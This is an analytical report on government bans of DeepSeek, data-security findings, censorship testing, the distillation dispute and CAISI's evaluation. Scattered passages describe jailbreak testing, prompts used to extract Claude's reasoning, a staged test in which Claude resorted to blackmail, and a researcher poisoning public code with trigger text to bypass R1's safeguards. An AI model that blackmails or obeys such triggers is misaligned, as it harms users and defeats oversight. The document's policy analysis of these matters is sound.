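| Arkansas | 6 March | DeepSeek, RedNote, Lemon8 |
| North Dakota | by mid-April | DeepSeek |
| Oklahoma | 21 March | DeepSeek |
| Alabama | 26 March | DeepSeek, Manus and "similar harmful technologies" |
| Kansas | 8 April | DeepSeek |

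(Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, from a start-up founded in China.)

Most of these governors were Republicans, but Hochul and Laura Kelly of Kansas were Democrats. Nebraska and Alabama came closest to judging technology by origin alone. Alabama's policy aimed to protect state systems from technology linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and it expressly excluded Taiwan. Government Technology's *2 More States Ban DeepSeek From State Devices, Citing Risks* reported that Governor Kay Ivey objected both to DeepSeek's and Manus's "affiliation with the Chinese government" and to the amount of data they collect.

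Oklahoma officials reviewed DeepSeek and found that it stored chats, files and IP addresses in China, which violated the state's existing data storage standard. They also found its safeguards weak. An American company that stored data the same way would presumably have violated the standard too.

In January 2026 Abbott added 26 names to Texas's list, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List* (2026). They include the AI developers Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, as well as the television makers Hisense and TCL, the battery maker CATL and the clothing retailer Shein. Abbott said the state's new cyber command had assessed the threat, but his announcement contains no finding about any particular company.

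### The device bill and the attorneys general

House Intelligence Committee members Josh Gottheimer (D-New Jersey) and Darin LaHood (R-Illinois) introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act on 6 February. The bill, modelled on the TikTok ban, would have barred federal employees from using DeepSeek, or any other AI application from its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, on government devices. ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices* noted exceptions for national security and research, so officials could still study the model. Gottheimer warned of surveillance and disinformation. LaHood said the bill would close "backdoor operations the company seeks to exploit for access", although nobody had publicly shown that such a backdoor existed.

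Jacky Rosen, a Democratic senator from Nevada, introduced a version in the Senate with Republican colleagues. The bill did not become law in 2025. On 3 March, its sponsors wrote to 47 governors and the mayor of Washington to urge them to ban DeepSeek themselves.

Three days later 21 state attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, asked congressional leaders to pass the bill. The Montana Department of Justice's *Support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) argues that China wants to steal American secrets and that DeepSeek gives it the means. As evidence of China's intent, Knudsen and his colleagues cited the hacking of the Treasury Department, a broader espionage campaign against people in government, and the Chinese balloon that crossed the country in 2023. These incidents are good evidence that China spies on the United States, but none of them involved DeepSeek.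 The claim about DeepSeek depends almost entirely on one ABC News story about hidden code. The attorneys general also called the product "the Chinese Communist Party's DeepSeek AI Software", although a hedge fund owns DeepSeek.

### Privacy law and national security abroad

In late January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, for what purposes, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the reply "totally insufficient", as quoted in TechRadar's *More US government departments ban controversial AI model DeepSeek*, and on 30 January it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

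The order protected ordinary users rather than government secrets, and it enforced a law that applies to companies from every country. The same authority had blocked ChatGPT on similar grounds in March 2023 and lifted the block about four weeks later, when OpenAI changed its practices. The authority opened an investigation of DeepSeek alongside the order but does not appear to have announced a final ruling. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority began a separate case on whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that the chatbot can produce false information. It closed that case around the turn of the year, after the company promised clearer warnings.

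Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, barred government departments from using DeepSeek in early February because officials feared that information would leak to China. On 4 February, after a security assessment, Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, described the approach as country-agnostic. Some scepticism is fair, because the order named one Chinese company and Australia had already removed TikTok from government devices. Canada restricted the chatbot on some government phones in the same period.

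South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, published a year later. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, examined how the app handled the public's data, and DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads in mid-February.

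The commission reported in April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. The data included users' prompts, which went to Beijing Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had used that company's services for security and to improve the product. It stopped transferring the prompts on 10 April, and the commission told it to delete those it had already sent. The app returned to Korean app stores on 28 April.

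A company can fix the problems that a privacy regulator identifies. In South Korea, DeepSeek returned less than three months after its suspension. But it has no comparable way to satisfy a government that objects to its location, because it will be subject to Chinese law as long as it stays in China.

### What the evidence on data showed

The strongest evidence came from DeepSeek's own privacy policy, which says that users' text is stored on servers in China. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) notes that the policy also allows DeepSeek to comply with government requests for data. The attorneys general added that DeepSeek collects keystroke patterns, which can help identify a person by their typing rhythm. Any claim that the Chinese government has read this data is still an inference.

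China's National Intelligence Law, in force since 2017, supports that inference. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work and to keep its secrets, and Article 14 allows the intelligence services to ask for such help. Some lawyers stress that Article 7 requires help "in accordance with law", and doubt that it gives officials unlimited power. But a Chinese company has no independent court in which to fight a request, and the secrecy duty would probably stop it from telling its users. American law also lets the government compel companies to hand over data, including foreigners' messages, though a court supervises much of this. These differences in legal constraints matter, but it matters more to an American official which government would read the files.

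The law creates a risk, but it is not evidence that anyone has acted on it. Because it applies to every company in China, it supports a list like Nebraska's better than an order that names only DeepSeek. By this argument, R1 and other chatbots differ from other Chinese products only in that people tell them a great deal.

On 29 January, the cloud security company Wiz reported that it had found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of records, including chat histories and details of internal systems. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. Wiz showed that a stranger could have read the data, but not that anyone hostile did. This was a proven security failure, but it is better evidence about a young company that had grown very fast than about the Chinese government, whose officials would hardly need an unprotected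 database to get data stored in China. American companies make such mistakes too. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations.

NowSecure, an American company that tests mobile software, found that DeepSeek's iPhone app had switched off App Transport Security, the iOS feature that makes apps encrypt their connections. The app sent some information about the user's device unencrypted, so someone on the same network, such as a hotel's, could read or alter it. This flaw is a good reason to keep the app off officials' phones, but DeepSeek could fix it with an update, and it would be just as serious in an American app.

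The claim about hidden code had the most political effect and the weakest support. Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, deciphered a script on DeepSeek's web login page and found links to systems belonging to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that US regulators had barred from the American market. The Associated Press asked other experts, who confirmed that the code was there. They saw no data go to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America, but they couldn't rule out that it happened for some users. Feroot had not examined the phone app.

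Officials made this finding sound stronger as they repeated it. Youngkin wrote that the DeepSeek application contained code "capable of transmitting" login information to China Mobile, which raised "the possibility" that the Chinese government might see it. His wording was fairly careful, but he placed the code in the application, when it had been found on the website. In their letter to Florida's governor, published by the Office of Rep. LaHood (2025), Gottheimer and LaHood wrote that research had shown DeepSeek's code to be "directly linked to the Chinese Communist Party". The attorneys general quoted ABC's description of a built-in capability to send data "directly to the Chinese government". China Mobile, a state telecoms company, does answer to the state, but code that could contact it is several steps away from a channel to Chinese intelligence. The code may also have an innocent explanation,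 since Chinese apps often let people log in through their mobile carrier.

The hidden code also matters less than its prominence suggests. DeepSeek had already told users that their text went to China. The Chinese government could ask DeepSeek for that text, so a secret link to China Mobile would add little.

### The app and the weights

These arguments about data all apply to DeepSeek's hosted service, not to model weights running on an American server. Thousands of Pentagon staff, for example, kept using DeepSeek through Ask Sage, an authorised software platform, as the department blocked DeepSeek's website. Ask Sage's founder, Nicolas Chaillan, told Bloomberg that the platform did not connect them directly to Chinese servers.

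Only one of Youngkin's four findings, the test of harmful requests, applies to the model wherever it runs. The network company Cisco had found that R1 failed to block any of the harmful prompts in its jailbreak test. Youngkin worried that people could use this weakness to generate malicious content. That is a fair concern about the model's public release, but banning the model from state laptops does little to address it unless Virginia is worried about misuse by its own employees.

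Universities had to work out what such orders meant for researchers. Several distinguished the app from the weights more clearly than the politicians did. The University of Notre Dame's *DeepSeek Explained* compares the model to an engine and the chatbot to a car built around it. Missouri S&T, a public university, told staff not to use DeepSeek's website, app or programming interface, but allowed them to run the model locally or through Amazon's cloud if they used only public data. The University of Victoria in Canada blocked the app but let researchers download the model, which UVic (2025) described as "currently not known to be high-risk". Washington University in St. Louis was more cautious. Its *Specific guidance on the use of generative AI* acknowledges the difference but does not say the local versions are safe.

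Virginia's order covers any "application" that DeepSeek develops, and it isn't obvious whether that includes a file of weights. Virginia Tech took the order to mean the website and the app, and it refers researchers who want to work with downloaded models to its computing centre for advice (*Commonwealth of Virginia Executive Order restricts access to DeepSeek*, 2025). The state's universities also disagreed about networks. Virginia Tech blocked DeepSeek for everyone on campus, including students, whereas Bryan (2025), in *Executive Order Bans the Use of DeepSeek*, told staff at James Madison University that students were exempt and could still use DeepSeek on the university's network.

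The Department of Energy had the broadest ban. By August 2025 it had prohibited DeepSeek's online service and open-weights models on its own devices, on equipment that others bought with its money, and on anything connected to its networks. In *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025*, Ewart and Nomura (2025) told employees of the University of Idaho, which depends on federal research grants, about the ban and instructed them to delete any copies they had downloaded. Idaho's state government had not banned DeepSeek at the time.

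Fear that data will flow to China cannot explain a ban on downloaded weights. The department might have had other grounds. A developer could train hidden behaviour into a model, as described earlier, and someone could tamper with the files on a download site, though that can happen to a model from any country. Telling staff to avoid DeepSeek altogether is also much easier than explaining which versions are safe. These grounds are reasonable, but they require evidence about the model or an argument about administrative burden, and the findings of Wiz, NowSecure and Feroot provide neither.

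### The case for blocking the app anyway

Defenders of the bans can accept most of this. Asked about his bill, Gottheimer said "We're right to be vigilant" (Confino, 2025, *Congressman sponsoring DeepSeek ban says China has 'tried many, many' times*). Oklahoma's governor, Kevin Stitt, said his state was "not going to take chances" with its residents' data. Blocking an app is worthwhile if the expected harm (the probability of misuse times the damage it would do) is greater than what officials lose without the app. Most lose almost nothing, because they can use an approved American chatbot instead, so even a small probability of misuse is enough to justify a block. An agency also can't wait for proof of misuse, since it couldn't see what happened to a document after an employee pasted it into the chat. Judge Tatel accepted similar reasoning about Kaspersky.

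This is a good argument for blocking the hosted service on government devices, and it doesn't depend on the hidden code or any claim that DeepSeek's staff are spies. A general rule against unapproved chatbots could in principle provide the same protection without mentioning China, and it would also protect data from careless American companies. But the Pentagon's experience in January suggests that general rules don't stop people from trying a famous new product, while blocking a named website at least stops them from using that site.

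Jim Coyle, an executive at the mobile security company Lookout, made a different objection in Government Technology's *Where's DeepSeek Banned?*. By his company's count, millions of apps communicate with servers in China, and he wondered why officials worried about DeepSeek and TikTok but not the shopping app Temu. He suspected that politics was part of the reason. He would block traffic to China from any app. Lookout sells products to address this problem, so he had an interest in making it look large, but his rule fits the concern about data better than a list of banned apps does. It would block DeepSeek's app and many lesser-known ones, but allow a copy of R1 that never contacts China.

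The argument that a ban does little harm weakens when the ban includes the model's weights, because researchers then lose something they cannot easily replace. Two of the Energy Department's national laboratories studied DeepSeek under controlled conditions and compared it with the alternatives they had. FedScoop's *Department of Energy national labs studied DeepSeek, and 'positives' may be approved* reported remarks on the results from August 2025 by Bridget Carper, a deputy chief information officer at the department. She said that there was value in testing open models, and that the laboratories had found a couple of useful things in DeepSeek "that we may approve".

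## The House China committee's report and the distillation charge

On 16 April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, a bipartisan panel that investigates competition with China, released a report called *DeepSeek Unmasked*. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, presented the report, which is 16 pages long according to The Federalist's *AI Company DeepSeek ‘Funnels’ American User Data To Red China* (2025). It made a longer case than most officials who banned DeepSeek's app in early 2025, who gave their reasons in a paragraph or two.

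In its summary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" and reported four findings. The committee said that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through systems connected to a Chinese military company, and that it covertly manipulates its answers to match Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. It also said that DeepSeek very probably made its model by unlawful distillation, which the committee called stealing from American models, and that the model appears to run on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that now require a licence to export to China.

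The committee's findings on data and propaganda concern what happens to people who use DeepSeek. Its findings on distillation and chips raised a new kind of objection, about how the company made its model. The committee accused DeepSeek of wronging American companies and evading American export law. Such misconduct may be a good reason to refuse the model, but it wouldn't make the model dangerous to use.

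### How sure the committee was

The committee stated its findings on data and propaganda as fact. It called distillation "highly likely", and it hedged the chip finding twice, with "appears" and "reportedly". Some of this caution disappeared the same day. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), Moolenaar declared "We now know this tool exploited U.S. AI models", and his staff wrote that DeepSeek had trained on unlawfully obtained material. The Democrats put out their own version of the announcement, the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), in which DeepSeek had only "likely" done so. (Both versions misspell the name of DeepSeek's founder.)

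The report's summary stated the finding on data more firmly than the body did. The committee relied on DeepSeek's privacy policy and its link to China Mobile, the state telecoms company whose code Feroot had found on the login page. It wrote that this link ensured that Americans' data passed through networks the Chinese government controls. But CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* quotes the committee's concession that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed", which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

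*US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) reports that DeepSeek did not answer requests for comment. It also quotes Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, who pointed out that American models collect users' data too and that their makers don't explain what they do with it. This is a fair complaint about privacy, but it doesn't address the committee's worry about which government could demand the data.

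### Where the 85% came from

The committee's most repeated claim, as reported in Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025), was that DeepSeek's chatbot "alters or suppresses" its responses in 85% of cases involving topics the Party considers politically sensitive.

The figure almost certainly comes from a test that Ian Webster, co-founder of the AI testing company Promptfoo, ran soon after R1's release. His *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* describes a set of 1,360 prompts, and 1,156 is exactly 85% of 1,360.

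Webster began with questions on subjects that he expected the Party to censor, such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping. He used a model to generate more, until he had about 20 for each subject, and put them all to R1. He noticed that when R1 refused, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock statement in the tone of a government spokesman. So he counted a prompt as censored whenever the reply lacked the marker that ends R1's reasoning. This is a clever shortcut, but Webster did not check whether the other answers were accurate, so a slanted answer that included reasoning would have counted as uncensored.

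The figure also depends heavily on his choice of prompts. He picked ones he thought R1 would refuse, and he explained that the 15% it answered were mostly not specific enough to China. He would have got a lower figure with blander questions and perhaps close to 100% with more pointed ones. Some of his prompts also ask for more than information, such as one requesting ways to get round media restrictions and broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. Reporters from Ars Technica, in an article reposted as Kowatek's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, tried some of the same prompts and got detailed answers to a few that R1 had refused to answer for Webster, so the same set might not give 85% twice.

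None of this describes ordinary use, where people mostly want help with things like emails or spreadsheets. If one question in 200 touched a subject on Webster's list and R1 refused 85% of those, it would censor about 0.4% of its answers. One in 200 is a guess, but the true share for American users is very unlikely to be large.

Descriptions of the figure soon dropped the qualification about sensitive topics. Moolenaar's staff announced that "More than 85% of DeepSeek's responses" suppress content about democracy, Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights. The Taipei Times reported that DeepSeek altered or suppressed up to 85% of responses, and Taiwan News reported that it suppressed more than 85% of content related to Taiwan. Webster had measured neither of these. The Democrats left the number out of their announcement.

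The committee's own examples were better evidence. When asked "What is the political status of Taiwan?", the chatbot proposed talking about maths, coding and logic instead. It gave the same reply to "Tell me something about Taiwan" and to a question about who Lai Ching-te is. A schoolchild might ask about Lai, who is Taiwan's president. These exchanges can't show how often this happens, but they show that DeepSeek's censorship affects people with no interest in dissident politics.

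According to Taiwan News, the committee described two layers of censorship, an automated filter that deletes answers before they appear and biases within the model. A company that downloads the weights gets the biases but not the filter. Webster found the biases crude. People could get round them by asking for fiction or setting the question in another country. He expected others to produce unrestricted versions before long, and Perplexity released R1 1776 within weeks. Later testers measured the biases that remain in the weights more carefully.

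### Restricted chips and the letter to Nvidia

The chip allegation centred on another number, "over 60,000 Nvidia chips", which was the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate of everything DeepSeek could use. Huot-Marchand lists A100s, H100s, H800s and H20s among them. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, had a cluster of 10,000 A100s, which it had reportedly bought before the first export controls of October 2022. The H800 and H20 had been legal to sell to China for a time, as Amodei had pointed out. Only the H100 had been barred from sale to China since its launch.

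The committee was careful to write that tens of thousands of the chips are "currently restricted" from export. That could be true even if DeepSeek bought nearly all of them lawfully. To show a violation, investigators would need to know which chips DeepSeek acquired, when, and through whom. They had some reason to look, because the Commerce Department was investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained chips through Singapore, and Singapore had charged three people over illegal exports of Nvidia chips.

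Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Nvidia on the day of the report and gave it until 30 April to reply. They asked for its communications with DeepSeek, any contracts with restricted Chinese entities and, according to CTech, a list of customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought at least 499 AI chips since 2020. Nvidia said publicly that it follows the government's directions "to the letter". It said the revenue it books in Singapore reflects shipments to other places, including the United States and Taiwan, but not China.

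The committee also accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of having a chip designed "to exploit regulatory loopholes" after the October 2023 rules. But a chip that stays under a legal limit obeys the law, so the complaint is about where the government set the limit. The government was then lowering it. Nvidia disclosed that week that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, which it expected to cost $5.5 billion in the quarter.

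The House Select Committee on China raised a more serious allegation in a second report in April 2026. It cited a story in The Information that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. A senior Trump administration official confirmed this to Reuters. If the official was right, somebody broke the export rules, regardless of when the chips were bought. But the official was anonymous, and the claim concerns a successor to R1.

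Most of the recommendations in *DeepSeek Unmasked* followed from the chip finding. The committee wanted more money for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, rewards for whistleblowers, and controls on remote access to data centres. It also wanted agencies to prepare for "strategic surprise", meaning a sudden Chinese advance. Although its evidence concerned one company, it recommended that federal agencies stop buying or using AI models from any Chinese developer. Members of both parties turned that idea into the No Adversarial AI Act that June.

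### How distillation through an interface works

Distillation usually happens inside one company. DeepSeek used R1 to train six smaller models and invites others to do the same. The charge is that DeepSeek used other companies' models as teachers without permission.

The copier needs only the access a paying customer gets. It opens accounts with, say, OpenAI, and uses a program to send thousands of prompts through the programming interface, concentrating on the skills it wants, such as mathematics or coding. It discards the bad replies and trains its own model on the rest, adjusting the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each successive word of the original model's answers. The copier never sees the original model's weights, so it ends up with a different model that has learned to answer similarly.

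A teacher model can also score the attempts of the copier's model against a list of criteria, and the scores then serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. This is useful for work that simple rules can't grade, such as an essay.

A teacher model's reasoning is more useful for training a student model than its answers alone, because the answers don't show the method. This is partly why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. Copiers can try to extract a model's reasoning through prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that gave Claude, the company's model, a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it, step by step. The result may not be how Claude reached the answer, but it can still be good training material.

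The company that runs the teacher model has the best evidence of distillation in its own logs. A single prompt asking for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations on it are hard to explain as ordinary use when they come from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods and send requests in a coordinated pattern. Internet addresses and account details may then link the accounts to a particular company.

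Outsiders have to work from the student model's answers, which are weaker evidence. V3, R1's base model, often introduced itself as ChatGPT. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, takes this as a sign of substantial distillation. But the web is full of text copied from ChatGPT, and a model trained on web pages could pick up the habit without anyone intending it. This explanation works less well for similarities to o1's hidden reasoning, since hardly any of that reasoning was on the web. Only OpenAI could properly check for those similarities.

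### The evidence about R1

OpenAI told the committee that it had compared R1's answers with those of its own models and found similar "reasoning structures and phrase patterns". It said an internal review had found that DeepSeek employees bypassed its protections to extract reasoning. In testimony quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI said they had also used its models "to grade model responses and filter and transform training data". American companies told the committee that DeepSeek staff had bought "dozens" of accounts under aliases, paying through international banking channels.

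This account is fairly specific and fits the way distillation works, but it comes entirely from DeepSeek's competitors, who did not publish the logs. The committee appears to have relied on what they said, so "highly likely" reflects its trust in them.

DeepSeek's researchers have partly answered the charge. When *Nature* published their R1 paper in September 2025, Guo and colleagues added that they had not deliberately included output from OpenAI's models in V3's training data. They acknowledged that the web pages they collected contained many answers written by those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. They also told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. OpenAI's account and DeepSeek's can't both be entirely right, and outsiders have no way to decide between them.

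Even if OpenAI is right, distillation may explain only a modest part of R1. The experimental R1-Zero made its large gains in mathematics through training with rules that checked final answers, which required no teacher model. Distilled outputs would have been most useful in the readable examples that started R1's training and in the larger set of answers used later. Mahmood, a critic of DeepSeek, estimates that its researchers originally used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples. CSIS, the Washington research institute, warned in March 2025 that dismissing DeepSeek's work as theft and propaganda would be "a great mistake", because the company had made real technical advances.

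### The charge in 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, The News reported from Reuters. OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs automatically and had sent requests through third-party routing services to hide where they came from. It said most of the hostile distillation it saw seemed to come from China, and some from Russia. Moolenaar responded that Chinese companies would carry on "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek" (Taipei Times, 2026). Ten months earlier, his committee had said it was highly likely that DeepSeek had done this. Also on 12 February, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its Gemini model's reasoning, and it did not confine the problem to China.

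Anthropic gave figures for the distillation charge on 23 February, accusing three Chinese companies of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 such accounts at once.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
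| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It also said it had detected MiniMax's distillation while it was under way, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic described DeepSeek asking Claude for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. DeepSeek was probably training its own models to avoid those subjects, which would mean an American model was helping to build Chinese censorship.

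DeepSeek accounts for 150,000 of these exchanges, less than 1%, and it isn't clear whether that is a lot. If each exchange held 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of the text used to train V3. But late training uses far less data. R1's set of selected answers held about 800,000 samples, so 150,000 good ones would be a large addition. Anthropic gave no dates for the DeepSeek campaign, so its figures can't show how DeepSeek made R1.

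Besides wanting to stop the copying, Anthropic has an interest in defending export controls, which it has long supported. It argued in the same post that distillation explains much of China's apparent progress, and that R1 and its successors therefore do not show that the controls have failed. That may be true, but Anthropic didn't measure how much any of the three companies gained from distillation.

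The committee took up the subject at a hearing on 16 April 2026, exactly a year after *DeepSeek Unmasked*, and published its second report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. Much of the new material concerned the resellers. One of them, Chatfire, supplied more than 70 smaller dealers and handled over $1 million of model use a day. Shops on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, openly sold access to Claude, and the top listings showed 50,000 transactions. The resellers' traffic runs over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which the committee called the "critical backbone" of unauthorised access. It argued that companies answerable to the Chinese state can therefore see every prompt and answer. But the traffic is harder to interpret because the resellers also serve ordinary Chinese programmers who want a product its maker won't sell them. Anthropic observed that one reseller mixed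 distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a research group close to the Trump administration, testified that Chinese AI development is "largely founded on" distilling American models. He argued that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones by about seven months, and that independent research would be very unlikely to produce such a regular gap. But Chinese labs might also stay a steady distance behind because they learn from American labs' papers or have fewer chips. Mahmood also conceded that it is "hard to estimate" how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

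In a White House memo a week later, on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to WYSU (2026). China's embassy in Washington called this "pure slander" and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, PC Gamer reported. The State Department named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable asking its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

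On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). According to MeriTalk, the agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called the methods "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of them, as reported in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). This is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* noted that the agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it disguised its requests.

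The advisory's boldest claim, as quoted by CyberScoop, was that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish. In the public figures, the borrowed tokens number in the billions, very few compared with the trillions in a large model's training text, though they may be far more valuable. Kimi K3's results also count against the claim. It had beaten several leading American models on some benchmarks that July, which would be unlikely through pure imitation, so Moonshot presumably added something of its own.

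### Theft or breach of contract

In 2025 the committee called DeepSeek's distillation "unlawful" and a form of stealing. A year later it summarised the same finding as "adversarial or unauthorized distillation" that violated American companies' terms of service. It said it was using "steal" in a "broader strategic sense", because some of the conduct it described was plainly illegal and some exploited gaps in the law.

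The contract claim is the easiest to make. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, so if DeepSeek's staff did what OpenAI alleges, they broke an agreement. OpenAI could in principle sue for damages, though it would have trouble collecting from a company in China that signed up under false names.

Theft is harder to establish. OpenAI still has its model, and its terms give customers ownership of the output. Copyright offers little help, since a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that a work needs a human author. A model's ordinary answers are not trade secrets, because any customer can see them. Its hidden reasoning is a better candidate for trade-secret protection, particularly if somebody used tricks to extract it. Prosecutors might also treat fake accounts as fraud or unauthorised access to a computer, but courts have been reluctant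 to treat breaking a website's terms as a crime.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had taken more than 1,000 confidential files while secretly running a start-up in China, which is a clearer case of theft than distillation. The committee wants the law to treat distillation similarly. It asked Congress to have the Justice Department consider espionage charges, and to define hostile distillation as a controlled transfer of technology. Its proposed definition would cover someone who only broke a ban on training competing models. Congress would not need the new definition if existing law already made that theft.

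CyberScoop found the complaint ironic, because OpenAI and other American developers face lawsuits for training on copyrighted work without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. An American company can answer that reading public web pages is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names to evade a ban. The case against the Chinese companies is strongest on this deception and weakest on the mere use of another's work without permission, since the accusers also used such work to build their own models.

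### Biological, cyber and loss-of-control risk

None of the four findings in *DeepSeek Unmasked* concerned help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or the risk of people losing control of a model. The committee came closest when it wrote, in a passage quoted by Business Now, that American companies use safeguards "to limit genuinely harmful content", whereas DeepSeek enforces the Party's line. Cisco's jailbreak test of R1 was already public and would have supported a separate finding on harmful content. The committee did want agencies to monitor China's progress towards very advanced AI and prepare for adversaries to use it, but that concern is about Chinese power and applies whichever model Americans run.

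Loss of control came up at the committee's hearing of 25 June 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a staged test in which Claude had resorted to blackmail, and said that models from every major laboratory behave similarly. Clark (2025) concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China", and recommended tighter chip controls and more government testing. His evidence concerned misalignment in general. His claim about China concerned who could supervise such models, and he offered no test of a Chinese one.

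The distillation charge later grew to include dangerous capabilities. OpenAI warned in a February 2026 memo that safeguards are often lost when a company copies a model's abilities, which makes misuse in biology and chemistry easier. Anthropic likewise wrote that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" protections against bioweapons and cyberattacks. This is plausible, because a company that asks Claude only about coding collects thousands of examples of good code but almost none of Claude refusing a dangerous request, so its model learns to code without learning to refuse. But developers normally train refusals separately. A Chinese company could do so too, and an American company that skipped this step would produce an equally unguarded model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supplied measurements to support its prediction about copied models.

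Kratsios also warned that distillation can remove the guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Removing those guardrails would not necessarily make a model more helpful to someone culturing a pathogen.

Mahmood gave the committee one concrete case of hidden behaviour in R1. A Western researcher working alone had planted text in public code repositories, at almost no cost, guessing that AI companies would collect it. DeepSeek did, and after R1's release the researcher could use the text as a trigger to get past the model's safeguards. Mahmood argued that Chinese intelligence could do the same to American models.

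## The US government's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

The House committee had built its case against DeepSeek from documents, company statements and other people's tests. On 30 September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, published results from its own tests of three DeepSeek models. CAISI found that the models trailed the best American ones and that their safeguards were far easier to defeat. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described the evaluation as the government's first comprehensive assessment of the company's models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, a much broader claim than the tests can support.

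### CAISI's new mandate

The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025) announced the AI Safety Institute's new name, CAISI. The institute kept its original job of testing for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", but it also gained work that depended on where a developer was based. It would compare the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and examine adversaries' systems for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence", including "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. The statement did not name any adversary.

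CAISI also had to guard American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation and help secure "US dominance of international AI standards". So the body that would evaluate Chinese models had a duty to promote their American competitors. That is a good reason to look closely at which models it chose to compare, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

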